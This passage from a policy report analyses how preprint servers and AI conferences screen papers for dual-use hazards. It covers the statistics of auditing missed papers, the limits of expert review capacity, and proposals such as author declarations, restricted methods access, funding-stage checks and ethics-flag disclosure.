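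To correct this, auditors weight each group by its size. If N is the number of papers in a group, n the number they read and m the number of misses they find, then:

estimated misses = sum over the groups of N × m / n

A typical result would be 16 misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, which gives an estimate of 5,000 × 16/2,000 + 95,000 × 0/1,000 = 40. That is much closer to 60, but it leaves out the misses in the larger group. Finding one miss in that group, which would happen about one time in five, would add 95 to the estimate. If the 1,000 papers sampled from the group contain no misses, up to about 285 could still remain in it.

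Targeting is therefore a good way to improve a screen, but certifying one requires a reasonably large random sample from every group, including the papers that a keyword filter dropped. If auditors read no papers from a group, they can't use weighting to work out how many misses it contains.

### What reviewers have time to read

Suppose a server receives 10,000 papers a month, of which 25 are hazardous. Its screen flags 500 papers, including 20 of the 25 hazardous ones, so its recall is 80%. The server's experts can read only 100 papers a month. The next table ranks the flagged papers by score.

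| Rank among flagged papers | Hazardous papers | Reviews per hazardous paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 10 | 10 |
| 101–200 | 4 | 25 |
| 201–300 | 3 | 33 |
| 301–400 | 2 | 50 |
| 401–500 | 1 | 100 |

If the experts read the top 100 and recognise every hazard, they catch ten of the 25 hazardous papers, so the whole process has a recall of 40%, half that of the screen alone. If they read flagged papers in order of arrival instead, a typical 100 would include only four hazardous ones, and recall would fall to 16%. If the server held every flagged paper until somebody had read it, the backlog would reach 4,800 papers after a year, which would take the experts four more years to read.

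The operator could raise the threshold until the screen flags only 100 papers a month. The experts would read the same papers and catch the same ten hazards, but the other 400 papers would now count as unflagged. One in 40 of those is hazardous, compared with one in 1,900 of the papers below the original threshold. A server should keep these two groups separate and report recall for the whole process, including the expert review.

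Experts who audit unflagged papers have less time to review flagged ones. If they spent ten of their 100 monthly reviews on randomly chosen unflagged papers, they would probably miss at most one more hazardous paper a month, but they would need 25 years to check 3,000 unflagged papers. A server will have to pay for a separate audit to usefully estimate how many hazardous papers it misses.

Experts' capacity to review papers can also be a reason to lower a threshold. The bioRxiv keyword filter kept 2,361 papers over two years, or about 98 a month, and GPT-4.1 would have flagged about 23 of those 98 at its measured rate. Experts with time for 100 papers a month could read everything the filter kept without using the model. That would eliminate the model's misses, but the experts would still not see papers the filter had wrongly excluded.

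### What the proposals would fix

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors declare dual-use content by ticking boxes. This would help with hazards that don't appear in the abstract, because authors know their own methods. It won't help when authors don't recognise the hazard or prefer not to mention it, so servers should not treat an unticked box as evidence of safety. From 2017 to 2019, journals piloted a scheme in which authors disclosed dual-use oversight in a free-text box, but it lacked the structure to record how they had assessed the risk, which tick boxes would provide. Servers should keep the answers private, since public tags would amount to a list of hazardous papers compiled by the people who know them best.

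A second proposal would keep abstracts open but give detailed methods only to researchers who prove their identity, as some databases of human genetic data already do. This would limit the damage from papers a screen misses, though it wouldn't help the screen find them. The restriction would have to cover a whole class of papers, because a rule for flagged papers alone would leave the missed ones open. Restricting whole classes would make it harder for outsiders to check results, so the classes would have to be narrow. For AI papers, the restriction would often also need to cover code and model weights.

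Sharma and colleagues also support risk checks at the funding stage, which let reviewers see planned experiments before anyone has written an abstract. These checks therefore address both missing details and favourable wording, and they happen while researchers can still change the plan. The new US policy goes further than the short self-assessment Sharma and colleagues have in mind, and penalises deliberately false answers. But funding checks can't catch dangerous results that nobody expected, and they miss work that their rules exclude.

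The Center for Health Security (2025), a research centre at Johns Hopkins, asked Congress to close two of those gaps by extending dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. This would address papers missed because the definition excludes them. The 2026 policy left out most computational work. It requires institutions that receive federal money to report potentially dangerous work paid for by others, but leaves broader controls on privately funded research to future legislation or regulation.

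Finally, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the committees that oversee laboratory safety use screening software to decide which submissions experts read first. This would help with limited capacity, but if members stopped reading the low-scoring submissions, the committees could miss dual-use work for all the same reasons the screening does.

For AI conferences, Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the issue without the ordinary reviewers learning about the earlier review. This would help when reviewers judge the same paper differently and, to some extent, when a paper has been reworded. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee did not flag 20 of the 23 papers that the first had flagged. Disclosure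 would have sent all 23 to an ethics reviewer if the authors had complied.

Some of those flags would have been wrong, so the flagged papers' authors would have had to answer the same mistaken complaint twice. Enforcement would also be uneven, because a later conference could look up an earlier flag from ICLR, which publishes its reviews, but NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

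Disclosure can't help with a paper that nobody has flagged. Nishi and colleagues' proposal for an early ethics review, before authors submit the full paper, is more promising. Reviewers would see the plan while the authors could still change the data or the experiments. But ICLR alone received 19,525 submissions in 2026, so a conference would need either many more ethics reviewers or another screen to choose which plans reviewers read.
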